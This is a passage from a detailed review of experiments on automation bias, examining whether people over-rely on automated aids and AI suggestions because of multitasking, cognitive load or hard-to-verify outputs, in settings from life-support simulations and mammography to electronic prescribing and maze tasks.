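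After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 aided operators, 18 followed it. Only one of the 14 unaided operators misdiagnosed the same fault, so the bias was about 36 percentage points. This bias did not differ reliably between the three kinds of aid.

Eleven of the 18 people who made these errors had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so incomplete checking can explain the errors of at most the other seven.

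The experiment therefore supports the later view less than the table suggests. Harder checks led operators to check a little less, but each operator met only one wrong diagnosis, which concerned the same fault for everyone, so the results can't show whether harder checks also led people to accept more errors. The operators also had two side tasks, which were noting the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. No group worked without these tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of multitasking from that of a hard check.

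Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies of the same kind in which incomplete checks played a larger part. In one, 21% of operators followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did. Most of them had not checked the diagnosis properly, and few operators who had looked at everything necessary accepted it.

### Looking without seeing

An operator may open all the right readings and still follow a wrong diagnosis for one of two reasons. She may notice that the readings contradict the aid but decide that the aid is right, or she may look at the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues call the second a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to experiments in which people fail to notice something directly in front of them.

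The timing of the clicks in the first experiment supported the second possibility. Operators who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because the numbers did not fit the diagnosis. Operators who followed it spent the same time on each reading as they did when the aid was right. Someone who noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway would probably have paused too. Confusion about the readings is also an unlikely explanation, since 13 of the 14 unaided operators diagnosed the fault correctly from the same information.

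The second experiment was a more direct test. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. All 88 students had the most automated aid, and 11 followed the wrong diagnosis. Half of all the students had seen the aid make a mistake earlier in the session, but only two of those 11 had.

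Six of the 11 had not completed the check. The other five had opened everything they needed, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fifth operator remembered all the contradictory information but had followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

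Four people are a small sample on which to base a concept. The operators were also questioned after the decision, so some of the four may have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then remembered it as the value that the diagnosis implied. This is less likely given that only four of the other 77 operators failed to recall everything they had checked. However, those 77 had just noticed that something was wrong, which would have helped their recall. The timing data from the first experiment do not depend on memory and come from more people, so the two experiments together are stronger evidence than either alone.

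Experienced people can also look at information without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their automation's mode, then made errors suggesting they had not registered the mode.

The second experiment gave little evidence that a long run of correct diagnoses gradually turns the check into a formality. Half of the operators received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and half received 20. Six operators in the first group and five in the second followed the wrong diagnosis, though with so few errors the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Among the operators who worked with the aid longest and had not seen it fail, trust ratings rose over the first three half-hour blocks, while the share of necessary readings they opened showed no reliable change and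 averaged 92%. An observer could not have judged from either measure how attentively they were reading the numbers.

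## What the systematic reviews found about hard-to-check tasks

In the flight simulations, people could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, so those studies could not show what people do when checking is hard. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) looked for an answer by comparing experiments that used different tasks. They searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015 and found 890 papers, of which 40 met their criteria. Only six of the 40 came from health care. Lyell and colleagues list the kinds of medical task researchers had studied by then: reading mammograms with software that marks possible cancers, reading electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with a computer's interpretation attached, and answering questions about written cases.

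To qualify for the review, a study had to involve people who could check the automation and could also do the task by hand. The first condition separates over-reliance from dependence. A driver with no map and no knowledge of the city cannot check a navigation system's route, so following it into a dead end is not over-reliance. The second condition means researchers could in principle measure how often people made errors without the aid, though not all of them did. The review therefore covers only checks that are hard but possible, and it offers no evidence about advice that people cannot check at all.

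A more troublesome criterion for inclusion in Lyell and Coiera's review was that work with automation resulted in errors. Applied strictly, this would exclude an experiment in which everyone checked so well that nobody made a mistake. Such results are most likely when the check is easy or people have only one task, so excluding them could distort either side of the comparison.

### Counting the steps in a check

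Lyell and Coiera grouped the tasks, noted what type of automation each one used and whether people had other work to do, and rated each task's verification complexity, which is how hard it is to check a supplied answer. Earlier researchers had described difficulty by the demands of the task or by the share of people who got it right, neither of which measures how hard checking is. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can check with one multiplication.

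Hondrich and Ruschemeier include steps that use information as well as those that acquire, transform or interpret it. The table counts all four kinds of step for two tasks. In the first, an automatic routine reports no engine fault and the pilot checks a gauge. In the second, a computer reads an electrocardiogram as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a doctor checks the tracing. The counts are worked examples, not Lyell and Coiera's scores.

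| Kind of step | Monitoring an engine gauge | Checking a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Look at the pointer | Find the heartbeats on the tracing; look for the small wave that normally comes before each one |
| Transform | None | Measure the gaps between beats |
| Interpret | Judge whether the pointer is in the normal range | Judge whether the gaps are irregular; judge whether the small waves are missing |
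| Use | None | Combine the two findings and compare them with the computer's diagnosis |
| Total | 2 steps | 6 steps |

The diagnosis is harder to check by this count, but the count depends on choices that the definition leaves open. A pilot with four gauges needs eight steps to check them all, more than the doctor needs. If measuring each gap between beats counts as a separate step, the doctor's total rises. A cardiologist may recognise the rhythm at a glance and need only a step or two. Two careful raters could therefore rank the same tasks differently.

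### What the comparison supports

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in experiments where people had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and were hard to verify. They concluded that the bias "appears to be associated with the degree of cognitive load experienced in decision tasks", not only with multitasking.

The single-task results refute the view that the bias requires multitasking. To show that the difficulty of checking causes the bias, researchers have to rule out the other differences between the studies.

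The most serious difficulty is that people make more mistakes on hard tasks even without an aid. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people miss 5% of problems on an easy task unaided and 15% with a faulty aid. On a hard task, they miss 40% unaided and 50% with a faulty aid. The faulty aid adds ten percentage points in both cases, but someone who saw only the aided figures would conclude that over-reliance was more than three times as common on the hard task. Lyell and Coiera acknowledge that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

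The aids also differed in how often they failed. The engine routine in the flight simulations usually failed repeatedly, whereas the life-support aid in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment was wrong only once. People have more reason to check an aid that keeps failing, so if diagnostic aids in experiments tend to be more reliable than monitoring aids, people might check the diagnostic aids less for that reason alone. Studies also differ in participants' training, their instructions and the consequences of an error, and each could affect how much people check.

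Verification complexity is especially hard to separate from diagnosis. If most complex checks involve diagnosis and most simple ones involve monitoring, either property could explain the pattern. Exceptions, such as monitoring tasks with long checks, help separate the two. In Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic monitoring experiment, a complete check took dozens of comparisons, yet students with an aid caught almost as many of the pairs the aid missed as students without one.

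If the number of steps were decisive, these students should have relied on the aid heavily. The experiment was small and they had little else to do, so it does not refute Lyell and Coiera, but it does suggest that something about diagnosis matters besides the number of steps a check takes. A diagnostic aid supplies an answer, and a doctor who has read "atrial fibrillation" may look for signs of it. She may also be unsure of her own reading, so a disagreement with the aid could mean that she is wrong. Someone who sees that two altitudes match has no reason for such doubt.

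Lyell and Coiera also made the ratings themselves. Reviewers who know that an experiment found automation bias may be more likely to rate its checking task as complicated, especially when the definition leaves so much to judgement. Ratings by people who had not seen the results would be more convincing.

The reviewers rated the steps in a check, but their conclusion is about the load people experience. A person who skips a six-step check may experience very little load. Their later prescribing experiment measured load directly, and its results partly contradict the conclusion.

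According to Hondrich and Ruschemeier, Lyell and Coiera's review reported that the most effective interventions against automation bias were those that reduced cognitive load. These included removing distractions from the surroundings and fitting the interface to the user's earlier training. Because the interventions deliberately changed people's work, they are better evidence of a cause than a comparison between unrelated tasks. But they don't favour hard checks over multitasking as the explanation, since removing distractions should also help if the cause is competing demands on attention.

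An aid that makes work feel easier does not necessarily reduce errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, they felt more confident and reported less mental burden, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Designers should aim to reduce the effort of checking, which a general rating of effort does not measure separately.

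### How two other reviews compare

Goddard and colleagues had already reviewed 74 studies and noted that automation bias also occurs outside multitasking. They named workload, task complexity and time constraints as situational pressures on people's cognitive resources. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes their conclusion that the bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields".

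Goddard and colleagues' list is compatible with both sides of the dispute. A higher workload can mean a second task or a harder first one, and a task can become more complex without any single check becoming harder. The list therefore supports the general idea that demanding work makes over-reliance more likely, but not the narrower claim that the difficulty of checking causes it. Their agreement with Lyell and Coiera is also not fully independent, because the two reviews cover many of the same years and may draw on some of the same experiments.

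A newer review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), covers mostly different research. It includes 35 studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants; eleven of the studies concerned health care. Romeo and Conti accepted only quantitative experiments in peer-reviewed journals, which they found through databases, reference lists and their own files. They named the demands of verification as one of several influences, along with professional expertise, knowledge of AI, how trust develops and the complexity of an AI system's explanations.

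Much of the evidence on verification concerns how much checking people did, not how much the task required, so it does not clearly confirm Lyell and Coiera. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on AI dashboards for selecting job applicants, in which people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. This is a good reason to want people to check, but it does not show that they check less when checking is harder. A comparison of dashboards in the same experiment is closer to that question. Dashboards that condensed the data more heavily led people to check less, but their decisions were no worse.

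In the study in their review most relevant to load, Zhang and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of people's brains and found that difficult decisions increased workload, which contributed to over-reliance. A decision that is hard to make is not always hard to check, but it is when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. In another experiment, Sato and colleagues gave people a signalling system that was right 70% of the time. Even under a high load, participants continued to divide their attention effectively and monitor the system.

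Three other studies found no general tendency to accept the AI's advice. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people making decisions about teachers' contracts were more likely to follow advice that matched their ethnic stereotypes. People can be selective in this way however easy or hard the advice is to check, so neither the number of steps nor the number of tasks would predict it.

Romeo and Conti also treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable. This simplification is reasonable for many purposes but unhelpful in this dispute, because the older view rests largely on studies of complacency, whereas Lyell and Coiera's counterexamples are mostly cases of people accepting diagnoses when they had no other task. A review that combines automation bias and complacency cannot easily show whether they have different causes.

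Romeo and Conti also state Lyell and Coiera's finding more strongly than the original review, which described an apparent association. Romeo and Conti write that cognitive overload "is considered the most significant factor" that stops people checking automation adequately, and that harder verification makes undue trust more likely. The original review compared 40 papers with few control groups, so it cannot rank causes.

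### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In a later experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice while doing a single demanding task, reading mammograms. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for reporting what a mammogram shows. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestion was always correct in the first ten cases but wrong in 12 of the remaining 40, so the radiologists had repeated chances to notice that the system made mistakes.

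| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists correctly rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, and the very experienced radiologists between five and six. The three experience groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would not know which of its radiologists could catch an error.

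These differences do not measure automation bias because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, Dratsch and colleagues did not compare the radiologists' performance with and without AI. The wrong suggestions reduced the inexperienced group's accuracy by about 40 points if the group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, but by about 20 points if it would have rated 40% correctly. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, so harder images could explain some of the difference.

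Very experienced radiologists are unlikely to normally rate fewer than half of mammograms correctly, though, so some of their drop in accuracy is probably due to over-reliance. They had no second task that could have caused it.

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, a radiologist had to read the mammogram to check a suggested category, which is the same work she would do without the suggestion. No group had an easier check, such as an earlier image beside the new one with the change already marked. The experiment therefore shows that over-reliance can happen when a check is hard, but not that the difficulty caused it or that an easier check would reduce it.

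The differences between the groups hint indirectly that people follow wrong advice less when it is easier to check. Experience makes a mammogram easier to read, and the most experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions least. The inexperienced ones were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. However, according to Romeo and Conti, errors of omission were similar in all three groups. Easier checking is also only one possible explanation, because experience brings confidence and a willingness to disagree, and less experienced radiologists would presumably make more mistakes unaided.

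Doctors reading electrocardiograms show a similar pattern. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues (2018) in which 30 physicians interpreted tracings, sometimes with an automatic diagnosis that was wrong half the time. Wrong diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows (trainee heart specialists) and from about 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Bond and colleagues did include tracings without a diagnosis, but like Dratsch and colleagues, they compared people with different levels of experience and did not test whether harder checks led to more errors.

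A record of where the radiologists looked would help show whether they skipped the check or made it and misjudged what they saw. Dratsch and colleagues planned to use eye tracking only in later work, according to RSNA (2023), the radiological society that published the experiment. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes another study that recorded gaze. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at these images less often and for less time. At least some of the misses therefore seem to come from searching less, as the explanations based on attention and effort predict, and not only from looking at a cancer without noticing it.

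## The prescribing experiment that measured mental load and checking

Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to cognitive load by comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. With several colleagues, they then tested the link in a single prescribing experiment with 120 medical students, which varied the amount of work but kept the people, the aid and the kind of decision the same. The experiment led to three papers, on errors (2017), cognitive load (2018) and checking (2019). All three describe the same students and patients, so they can't independently confirm one another.

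The simple scenarios listed three drugs and three other facts about the patient, such as a condition, a test result or an allergy. The complex ones listed eight drugs and nine other facts. A third type was simple but included an interruption. Each student completed each type once with correct alerts, once with wrong alerts and once with no aid. Lyell and colleagues expected the extra information to increase the bias.

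### More work did not produce more bias

With a faulty aid, the students made far more errors of both kinds in every version. The differences below are in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

| Scenario | Missed the dangerous drug, no aid | Missed it, no alert from faulty aid | Difference | Withheld the safe drug, no aid | Withheld it, false alert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
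| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 33.3 | 3.3% | 69.2% | 65.8 |
| Simple with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 24.5 | 6.0% | 59.5% | 53.5 |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 26.7 | 12.5% | 64.2% | 51.7 |

A clinical pharmacist judged the dangerous prescription to be potentially lethal in one of the nine scenarios, serious in five and significant in three.

The differences are largest in the simple scenarios. From simple to complex scenarios, the bias fell by 6.7 points for missed drugs and by 14.2 points for false alerts, whereas it should have risen if extra work made people rely more on the aid.

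Neither fall is good evidence that complexity protects people. Lyell and colleagues compared error rates between simple and complex scenarios but did not test whether the bias itself had changed. That change can be roughly estimated from their figures by treating the answers as independent, an approximation because the same students gave all of them. For missed drugs, the 95% range runs from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 10, so complexity could have made the bias moderately worse without the study detecting it. For false alerts, the range runs from a fall of about 28 points to almost no change, so a rise is unlikely.

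The error rate also had little room to rise. Students with a faulty aid already missed 79.2% of the dangerous drugs in simple scenarios, so complexity could have added at most 21 points. Lyell and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a 25-point difference between faulty alerts and no alerts, and an experiment of that size can easily miss a smaller difference.

Lyell and colleagues' own explanation was that the two levels of complexity may have been too close together. If the longer list had made the task harder, the unaided students should have missed dangerous drugs more often in complex scenarios, but their error rate rose only from 45.8% to 48.3%.

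An earlier experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt casts some doubt on this explanation. According to Lyell and colleagues, general practitioners in that experiment chose drugs for clinical cases that a panel had graded by difficulty. Difficulty affected how accurate the doctors were without advice, at least between the medium and the difficult cases, so the grades reflected real differences. But difficulty had no effect on how often the doctors made commission errors.

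The interruption had no detectable effect, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that interruptions don't matter. Each scenario had one interruption, a dose calculation, and afterwards the half-finished order was still on the screen to remind the student where she had stopped. Lyell and colleagues thought these cues might explain the result, and they accepted that more demanding competing work in a real ward might have an effect.

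Another problem is that some students never triggered the interruption, which appeared while a student was viewing drug information. The analysis leaves out 36 of the 120 unaided scenarios for this reason, but only 4 of the 120 with wrong alerts. So the table's 54.8% for unaided scenarios probably excludes many of the students who checked least, while the 79.3% for wrong alerts includes almost everyone.

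Another result suggests that the faulty aid did not simply make students careless. They also made mistakes unrelated to the alerts, mostly in copying prescriptions from the scenario into the system. General carelessness should have increased these mistakes, but there were 137 without an aid and 91 with wrong alerts.

### Lower load among the students who missed errors

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera reported the load measurements in *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2018), which examined whether high load causes automation bias. As expected, students found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding. But students who missed the dangerous drug showed lower load than students who caught it, both when the alerts were wrong and when there was no aid.

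The first of these findings partly eases the concern that the scenarios were too similar, because students felt the difference that the extra drugs and facts made. Unaided students also withheld the safe drug more often in complex scenarios (12.5% versus 3.3%), although they did not miss the dangerous one significantly more often.

Complexity can raise load even though errors went with low load, because the first finding compares scenarios and the second compares students within a scenario. For example, with invented ratings out of ten, students who catch the dangerous drug might average 5 in a simple scenario and 7 in a complex one, while those who miss it average 4 and 6. Both groups report more load in the complex scenario, and in each scenario the students who miss the drug report less load than those who catch it.

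The two meanings of cognitive load, demand and effort, can explain this. *Integrated learning*, a study in teacher education, measured them separately by asking people how difficult the material was and how much effort they made. In the prescribing experiment, the rise in load with complexity seems to reflect demand, and the difference in load between students who caught the drug and those who missed it seems to reflect effort.

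Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera interpret the gap as a sign that the students who missed errors had put too little effort into the task. In the 2019 paper, Lyell and colleagues connect this to the "cognitive miser", a person who prefers quick, adequate thinking to slower, more accurate thinking.

If this reading is right, overload was not the main cause of the missed drugs. An overloaded student should report a high load and then fail. Some students may have done this without it showing in the average, but they weren't typical.

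Unaided students who missed the drug also showed lower load, even though they had no alerts to rely on. Making little effort and missing an error go together with or without an aid, so the load finding doesn't explain what is special about automation. The aid could, however, increase the number of people who make little effort. Lyell and colleagues take roughly this view, and add that the pattern was weaker without the aid and that something other than automation bias may also reduce checking.

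The low load could also be a result of missing the error. A student who notices that a drug is dangerous has to confirm it, decide whether to drop the drug or lower the dose, and perhaps overrule an aid that gave no warning. A student who misses the danger just enters the prescription. The first student would report more load even if both had started with the same effort. To separate the two possibilities, an experimenter would have to measure effort before the student reaches the dangerous drug.

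Lyell and colleagues found no difference in load for commission errors, which they call curious. This suggests at least that a single explanation based on low effort will not account for both kinds of error.

### Which references the students opened

The system logged every visit to the drug reference. Lyell and colleagues used the log to see whether students had opened the page for the dangerous drug, or for the safe drug that had a false alert. They left out the interrupted scenarios because the interruption disturbed the checking.

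| Drug and aid | Opened its reference page | Errors among those who opened it | Errors among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, no aid | 47.1% (113 of 240) | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% (106 of 240) | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, no alert from faulty aid | 15.4% (37 of 240) | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 48.9% (111 of 227) | 45.9% | 82.8% |

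(The matching percentages in the last two rows are a coincidence. The counts behind them are different.)

Students looked up the drug about half the time, both when they worked without the aid and when an alert named the drug. When the aid was on but gave no alert about the drug, they looked it up less than a sixth of the time.

In the scenarios where the faulty aid said nothing about the dangerous drug, 203 out of 240 students never opened the page. This fits the effort explanation better than the overload explanation, since overloaded people should often open the page and then give up or misread it. Inattention could also explain why the students didn't open it.

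But the false alert may have contributed to students missing the dangerous drug. Whenever the faulty aid failed to flag that drug, it also raised a false alarm about another one. A student who had dealt with the false alarm might have thought she had found the problem in that case and relaxed. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that, because both faults always occurred together, they cannot fully separate the effects of checking on each kind of error. An experiment with a missing alert and no false one would show how much the missing alert contributed by itself.

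Students opened fewer pages with the faulty aid, but that cannot fully explain why they missed more drugs. Without an aid, they left the page closed in 127 scenarios and missed the drug in 73 of them. With the faulty aid, they left it closed in 203, which is 76 more. Even if they had missed the drug in all 76 additional scenarios, and the other 127 had gone just as they did without an aid, there would have been 149 misses rather than the 168 that occurred.

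So at least 19 misses, and probably more, had a cause other than students not opening the reference page. Students probably also made less use of what they already knew. Unaided students who never opened the page still caught the dangerous drug 42.5% of the time, presumably because they read the list, remembered the allergy and saw the conflict. With the faulty aid, students who didn't open the page caught the drug only 17.2% of the time. Putting the reference text beside each drug would make it easier to look things up, but wouldn't necessarily make anyone read the list with suspicion.

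### Opening the page and still getting it wrong

With the faulty aid, students who opened the page for the dangerous drug still prescribed it in 17 of 37 cases (46%). These cases resemble looking without seeing, the pattern that Manzey and colleagues found in their life-support simulation, but they account for only 17 of the 185 misses. The other 168 came from students who had not opened the page.

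Unaided students also missed the drug in 35% of the cases where they had opened the right page. The aid may have added ten or eleven percentage points to that rate, but with only 37 cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of these students probably misunderstood or skimmed the page for reasons unrelated to an aid. Two researchers, one of them a pharmacist, had checked that the pages gave clear and sufficient information.

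After false alerts, by contrast, students withheld the safe drug in 147 scenarios, and in 51 of these, about a third, they had opened the page that contradicted the alert. One possible reason, which Lyell and colleagues did not test, is that showing an alert is false is harder than confirming that a drug is dangerous. A student can confirm the danger by finding one warning on the page, but to rule it out she has to read everything relevant and trust that she has overlooked nothing. One student who did overrule a false alert gave as the reason, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information".

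Students also overrode some correct alerts, often explaining that the patient regularly took the drug or naming the condition it was meant to treat. Lyell and colleagues conclude that some students had trouble recognising when the aid was right as well as when it was wrong.

### Time spent reading

How long students read the references also mattered. For scenarios in which a student opened at least one reference page, Lyell and colleagues calculated the share of task time spent reading. They could do this for only 366 of these 466 scenarios, mainly because a software fault had lost task times.

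| Comparison | Share of task time spent reading references |
|---|---|
| No aid | 34.0% |
| Wrong alerts | 26.6% |
| Correct alerts | 18.2% |
| Simple scenarios | 33.6% |
| Complex scenarios | 19.5% |
| Missed the dangerous drug | 24.7% |
| Did not miss it | 28.4% |

Students read for a smaller share of the time with an aid, whether its alerts were right or wrong. Lyell and colleagues assigned the aid at random, so they can say with some confidence that it reduced checking. They also think it very likely that less checking caused more errors. This is plausible but less certain, because students chose how much to read. A conscientious student, or one who knows more about drugs, may both read longer and make fewer mistakes. Students differed in how much they checked, with 34 of the 120 opening at least one page in all six scenarios and 11 never opening any.

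The difference between students who missed the dangerous drug and those who did not was also quite small, under four percentage points. With false alerts, the difference was about six points (23.6% against 29.7%).

Complexity affected the share of time students spent reading much more than the faulty aid did, but students with eight drugs may not have checked less in total. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one. Multiplying these medians by the reading shares gives about 55 seconds of reading in a simple scenario and 63 seconds in a complex one. This estimate is rough because the medians also cover scenarios in which nobody opened a page. If it is about right, students with eight drugs read for slightly longer overall but spent about 8 seconds per drug instead of 18.

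Students gave each drug much less attention in the complex scenarios but did not miss more errors. Lyell and colleagues call this puzzling. They suggest that complexity may be a risk factor with a threshold, and that even the simple scenarios were above it. The result is also compatible with the cost-benefit account of checking, because if looking through three drugs already seems more trouble than it is worth, having to look through eight can't put many more people off.

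Students with a long list may instead have been choosier about what they looked up, and the log supports this. Only one page could reveal the dangerous drug, and students opened it almost as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones. Without an aid, the rates were 42.5% in complex scenarios and 51.7% in simple ones. With the faulty aid, they were 13.3% and 17.5%. Neither difference is statistically reliable. Among students who opened the page without an aid, somewhat fewer missed the drug in complex scenarios (29.4%) than in simple ones (40.3%). They may have opened it because they already had doubts. Skipping the pages of drugs that looked harmless would reduce reading time without increasing errors.

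### Does the experiment contradict the review?

In the experiment, raising cognitive load did not increase automation bias, and the students who missed errors were those with the lower load. At least for this task, these results count against the conclusion of Lyell and Coiera's review that automation bias is associated with the degree of cognitive load people experience. The review recommended reducing load as a remedy, but that would not obviously have helped these students.

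The results cast less doubt on their other idea, that people over-rely on an aid when its output is hard to verify, because the experiment only partly tested it. Lyell and colleagues varied task complexity, and how much verification complexity changed with it depended on which error the student had to find.

The difficulty of checking a false alert hardly changed, because the student still only had to look up the named drug. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether people accept more false alerts when checking is harder.

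When an alert was missing, the number of steps needed to check depended heavily on the scenario's complexity, because a student who wanted to be sure had to compare every drug with every other drug and with every other fact about the patient. A simple scenario had 3 pairs of drugs and 9 pairs of a drug and a fact, or 12 possible conflicts. A complex one had 28 and 72, or 100. If the number of steps were what mattered, this eightfold increase should have had some effect on the missed drugs, but there is no sign of one.

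This result counts against the view that over-reliance rises with verification complexity, but does not refute it. The search became longer, but each comparison was still between two things, so the strain on working memory at any one moment did not increase. Few students searched systematically, and even in the simple scenarios more than four in five did not open the crucial page when the aid was faulty, so there were few left for a harder check to discourage.

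The experiment provides less evidence about multitasking. The bias appeared without a deadline or a second task, but one brief interruption isn't enough to show whether competing work would have made it larger.

All the participants were students, and more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Without the aid, they missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs. An experienced doctor would recognise many of those dangers without opening a reference, so her error rate would start much lower. That would make it easier to see whether she relied more on the aid when the list was longer or the check was harder.

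## Experiments that make checking easier or harder

The prescribing experiment gave some students more drugs to go through, but looking up any one drug took the same effort in every version. To learn whether a harder check makes people over-rely on an aid, an experimenter has to change the check and keep the decision the same. Ezer, Fisk and Rogers did this in 2008 with a counting task. They gave 32 adults, half of them aged 65 to 74, an imperfect aid whose answer they could either accept or check by counting for themselves. People more often accepted the answer without counting when the penalty for checking rose, and less often when the penalty for errors rose.

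The experiment made checking harder without changing the task itself. It measured reliance on right and wrong answers together, so the results show that people check less when checking is harder, but not how many more errors they accept. Some of the extra reliance was probably sensible, because a check can take more effort than it is worth.

### Mazes with the route drawn in

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies, with 731 people recruited online, that varied how much effort it took to check an AI's suggestions. Each person had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Over-reliance was measured as the share of its wrong suggestions that people accepted. Everyone practised first and saw the AI make mistakes. Nobody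 had a second task or a deadline.

A person who sees only the AI's suggested exit has to solve the maze to check the suggestion. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could find the error by following the line. Drawing the route therefore made checking easier without changing the maze.

The estimates below come from Vasconcelos and colleagues' statistical models and appear to be in log-odds. On that scale, a reduction of 1.74 would take someone from accepting 50% of wrong suggestions to about 15%. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side.

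| Comparison | Maze | People | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route drawn, against no route | Small | 170 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Route drawn, against no route | Medium | 170 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Route drawn, against no route | Large | 170 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Route drawn, against written directions | Medium | 170 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Route drawn, against written directions | Large | 170 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
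| 50 cents for a right answer, against 1 cent | Large | 114 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Route drawn, against no route, with these rewards | Large | 114 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The drawn route clearly reduced over-reliance in large mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that it made no difference in small ones, where following a line is hardly less work than solving the maze. They may be right, but the interval for small mazes includes a reduction as large as the one in large mazes. People may also have accepted so few wrong suggestions in small mazes that a drawn route could not reduce the number much.

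Without a drawn route, people accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Checking a suggestion meant solving the maze, so a larger maze made both the task and the checking harder. People also make more mistakes in larger mazes without help, and no group worked without the AI, so some of the increase may not be over-reliance. This doesn't affect the comparisons in the table, because both groups in each one faced mazes of the same difficulty.

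The comparison with written directions is the most useful for the dispute about difficult checks. Participants in this version read the AI's route beside the maze as a list of moves, such as left, up and right. The list described the same kind of route as the drawn line, but people had to match each word to a step in the maze. This made the check harder without changing the task, and people accepted more wrong suggestions. In an unplanned analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found written directions no better than no explanation.

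So people with a single task over-relied more when the same information took more effort to use, as the later view predicts. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated experiments, but it is weakened by the lack of random assignment. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the group with written directions separately, using the same website and entry requirements, and compared it with people from their first study.

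Written directions could be harder because they take longer to follow and because a person has to keep her place in the list and in the maze at once, which may strain working memory. The study of rewards helps separate effort from overload. Each of its 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher, although neither the task nor the check had changed. So at least some people who could have checked for 1 cent did not make the effort.

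The participants were also under some time pressure. Most were paid a flat $4 for about 20 minutes' work, so they earned more per hour if they clicked through faster. A salaried doctor with no patients waiting might be more patient with a list of directions.

In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and earning less for a maze with one. The smaller reward went up or down after each choice until it settled near the point where the person liked both options equally. People gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn route than for written directions, and about 17 more for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one. They evidently noticed which explanations saved them work, but the study measured their preferences, not which errors they caught.

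Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested how far over-reliance could fall. They coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the result is based on only 45 cases. The design is also unrealistic, because a system that can colour its own illegal moves can already detect that its answer is wrong and should not recommend it.

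Even the ordinary drawn routes were unusually helpful, because a wrong answer always came with a visible mistake. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. They stopped both studies early because highlighting did not seem to have a large effect. They attribute this to the text being easy to skim, even in the harder version, which had five paragraphs instead of one. Some participants reported skimming.

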